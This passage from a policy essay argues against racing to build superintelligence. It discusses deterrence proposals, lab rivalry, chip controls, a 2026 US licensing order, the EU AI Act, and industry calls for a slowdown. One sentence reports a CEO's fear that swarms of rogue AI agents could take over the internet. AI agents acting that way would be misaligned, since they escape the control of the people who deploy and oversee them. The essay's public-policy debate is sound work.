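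A closer equivalent of nuclear deterrence would be a threat to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Hatz describes a proposal of this kind called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rival powers could each sabotage the other's data centres, so neither would dare to race for superintelligence. The proposal has serious problems. A country would need to know what its rival was building, and an attack on a data centre in China or the United States might start the sort of war that nuclear weapons are supposed to prevent. Still, under this proposal, deterrence is a reason not to build superintelligence first.

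The industry's history also weakens the defence. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, Anthropic's distrusted OpenAI, and Elon Musk started xAI out of similar distrust. Each group had an argument for entering the race as the responsible competitor, so four companies ended up racing instead of one working alone.

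A company that really is careful can make the world less safe by competing, even if it wins. Suppose a careless company working alone would run a 12% risk of catastrophe, and a careful company would run a 10% risk if it could take its time. If the careful company decides to compete, both hurry, which adds four percentage points to each company's risk. If the careful company then finishes first, the world faces a 14% risk instead of 12%. These numbers are invented, but Hatz cites a model in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous and spending on safety can increase the risk by encouraging companies to release their systems sooner.

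A defender could reply that a leader can use its lead to slow down at the end and make the system safe. Ord, whose study of the Manhattan Project Hatz summarises, doubts that the lead would last. Soviet spies got the main ideas out of Los Alamos despite wartime security, and Ord expects AI secrets to leak in the same way, which would leave the leader very little time to work on safety.

Competition with China is sometimes given as a reason to race to build AI. Häggström replies that Chinese leaders are no more likely than American ones to want the world destroyed. That is true, but two governments that both want to survive may still disagree about how dangerous a system is, and the less worried one will carry on. His reply therefore holds only if the two governments can agree on the danger and check what the other is doing. A company that cites China as its reason for racing should therefore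 press for talks with China.

Racing to build AI because "someone worse will do it" could still be justified in a particular case. If a reckless rival were months from success and nobody could stop it, a safer company might do good by getting there first. But people race for this reason much more often than they are justified in doing so.

### Can anyone still stop it?

Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights (the numbers that make it work), because anyone may have a copy. Nuclear weapons are easier to get rid of in this respect, since inspectors can watch a warhead being taken apart.

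Training the most capable AI models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which only a few firms can make. Hatz reports that many researchers want governments to control these chips much as they control uranium. Unlike uranium, chips give off no radiation, and they are harder to detect. Still, one study of arms control found that checking compliance with an AI treaty might be no harder than with nuclear treaties, if governments prepared the methods in advance.

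For now, stopping frontier AI development would be much easier than stopping the burning of fossil fuels, and no country would have to disarm while its enemy stayed armed. This makes AI development harder to justify. A government can say that its people would freeze without gas, but an AI company has no similar excuse for failing to pause.

Aaronson is right that bans have downsides of their own, and he gives the war on drugs as an example of the force governments may use to enforce them. A limit on a few dozen giant data centres would need far less policing than a ban on something people can grow at home. That might change if training AI became cheap enough for small groups.

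### Who has given permission?

Until recently, American AI companies could release almost any model they liked. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating what it called a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Under the order, the government gained no power to require a licence. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, until officials cleared it for general use in July.

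In *The Many Open Questions*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls this a de facto licensing system. He had made the argument at greater length in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank further to the right, describes it in much the same way. The administration finished the framework in August but didn't publish it. Conner notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether a company may also share them with foreign governments.

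This shows that a government can stop a release within days, but it is a poor form of authorisation. The Center for American Progress points out that no statute expressly gives the president this power, and that a president could secretly use it to favour a company in which his family had invested. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses the ordinary process.

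The officials may not be considering the risk of catastrophe. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* says the order tells security agencies to use a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones qualify. If so, the officials' approval might address the concerns of an American who fears cyberattacks, but not those of an American who fears extinction or a Zambian who fears either.

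The European Union has a better claim to have authorised some AI development, because an elected parliament and the member states' governments passed its AI Act after years of public argument. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission cannot stop anyone from training a model in California, and only about one in eighteen of the world's people live in the EU.

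Some company leaders now want governments to do more. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for companies to improve their models more slowly. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Amodei feared swarms of rogue AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Altman and Musk agreed with him the same day. Anthropic's policy chief asked for a national law that would require tests and let the government block unsafe models. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya replied that Amodei wanted to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

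Palihapitiya may be right that Anthropic would benefit, but a rule can be good even if it benefits the company that proposes it. It is more awkward that Anthropic also wants to deny China advanced chips while democracies seek China's cooperation on safety. China could object to that combination as the Soviet Union objected to the American plan of 1946.

Six days after the essay, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) reports for the Associated Press that they accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to government regulation.

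Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption, and Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Constantin (2026) adds in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the companies have nobody to ask for a waiver in Europe.

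The plaintiffs' lawyer has a point when he says that private deals between huge companies shouldn't determine how safe AI is, but the same objection applies to private decisions to go faster. American companies may currently need the government's permission to slow down together, although they never needed the public's permission to start the race. A shared slowdown would reduce the danger, and the people at risk would have good reason to welcome it, but it wouldn't give the companies the public's permission for whatever they went on to build.

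### Asking before it is built

The strongest reason not to treat nuclear weapons and fossil fuels as precedents for superhuman AI is that people could still be asked whether they want it, because companies haven't finished building it. It is too late to ask the world whether to invent nuclear weapons or build an economy on coal. A government that inherited an arsenal or a power grid can argue that it has to work with what already exists. AI companies can't make that argument, because they are choosing to create the situation that everyone else will inherit.

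Aaronson asks by what right anyone could take AI away from people who have already seen what it can do. That is a good question about the systems that a billion people use, but it has little force against a limit on systems that don't exist yet, since nobody would lose anything they now have. As with mirror life, the longer people wait to refuse the technology, the more they would have to give up.

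Häggström wants regulation to begin in the United States, where the leading companies are, and then to spread through binding international agreements. Foreigners would have no vote in an American election fought over AI, but their governments could at least bargain for them. Hatz describes a proposal called Chips for Peace, in which countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict chip supplies to countries that did not join. That would offer Zambia something in return for the risk, though critics fear that a club of rich countries would write the rules, as happened with nuclear weapons.

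Governments may not have long to arrange any of this. According to one study Hatz reviews, the great powers seriously discussed giving up control of the bomb only between about 1944 and 1951. By then the Soviet Union had tested a bomb too, and each side had an arsenal to protect.
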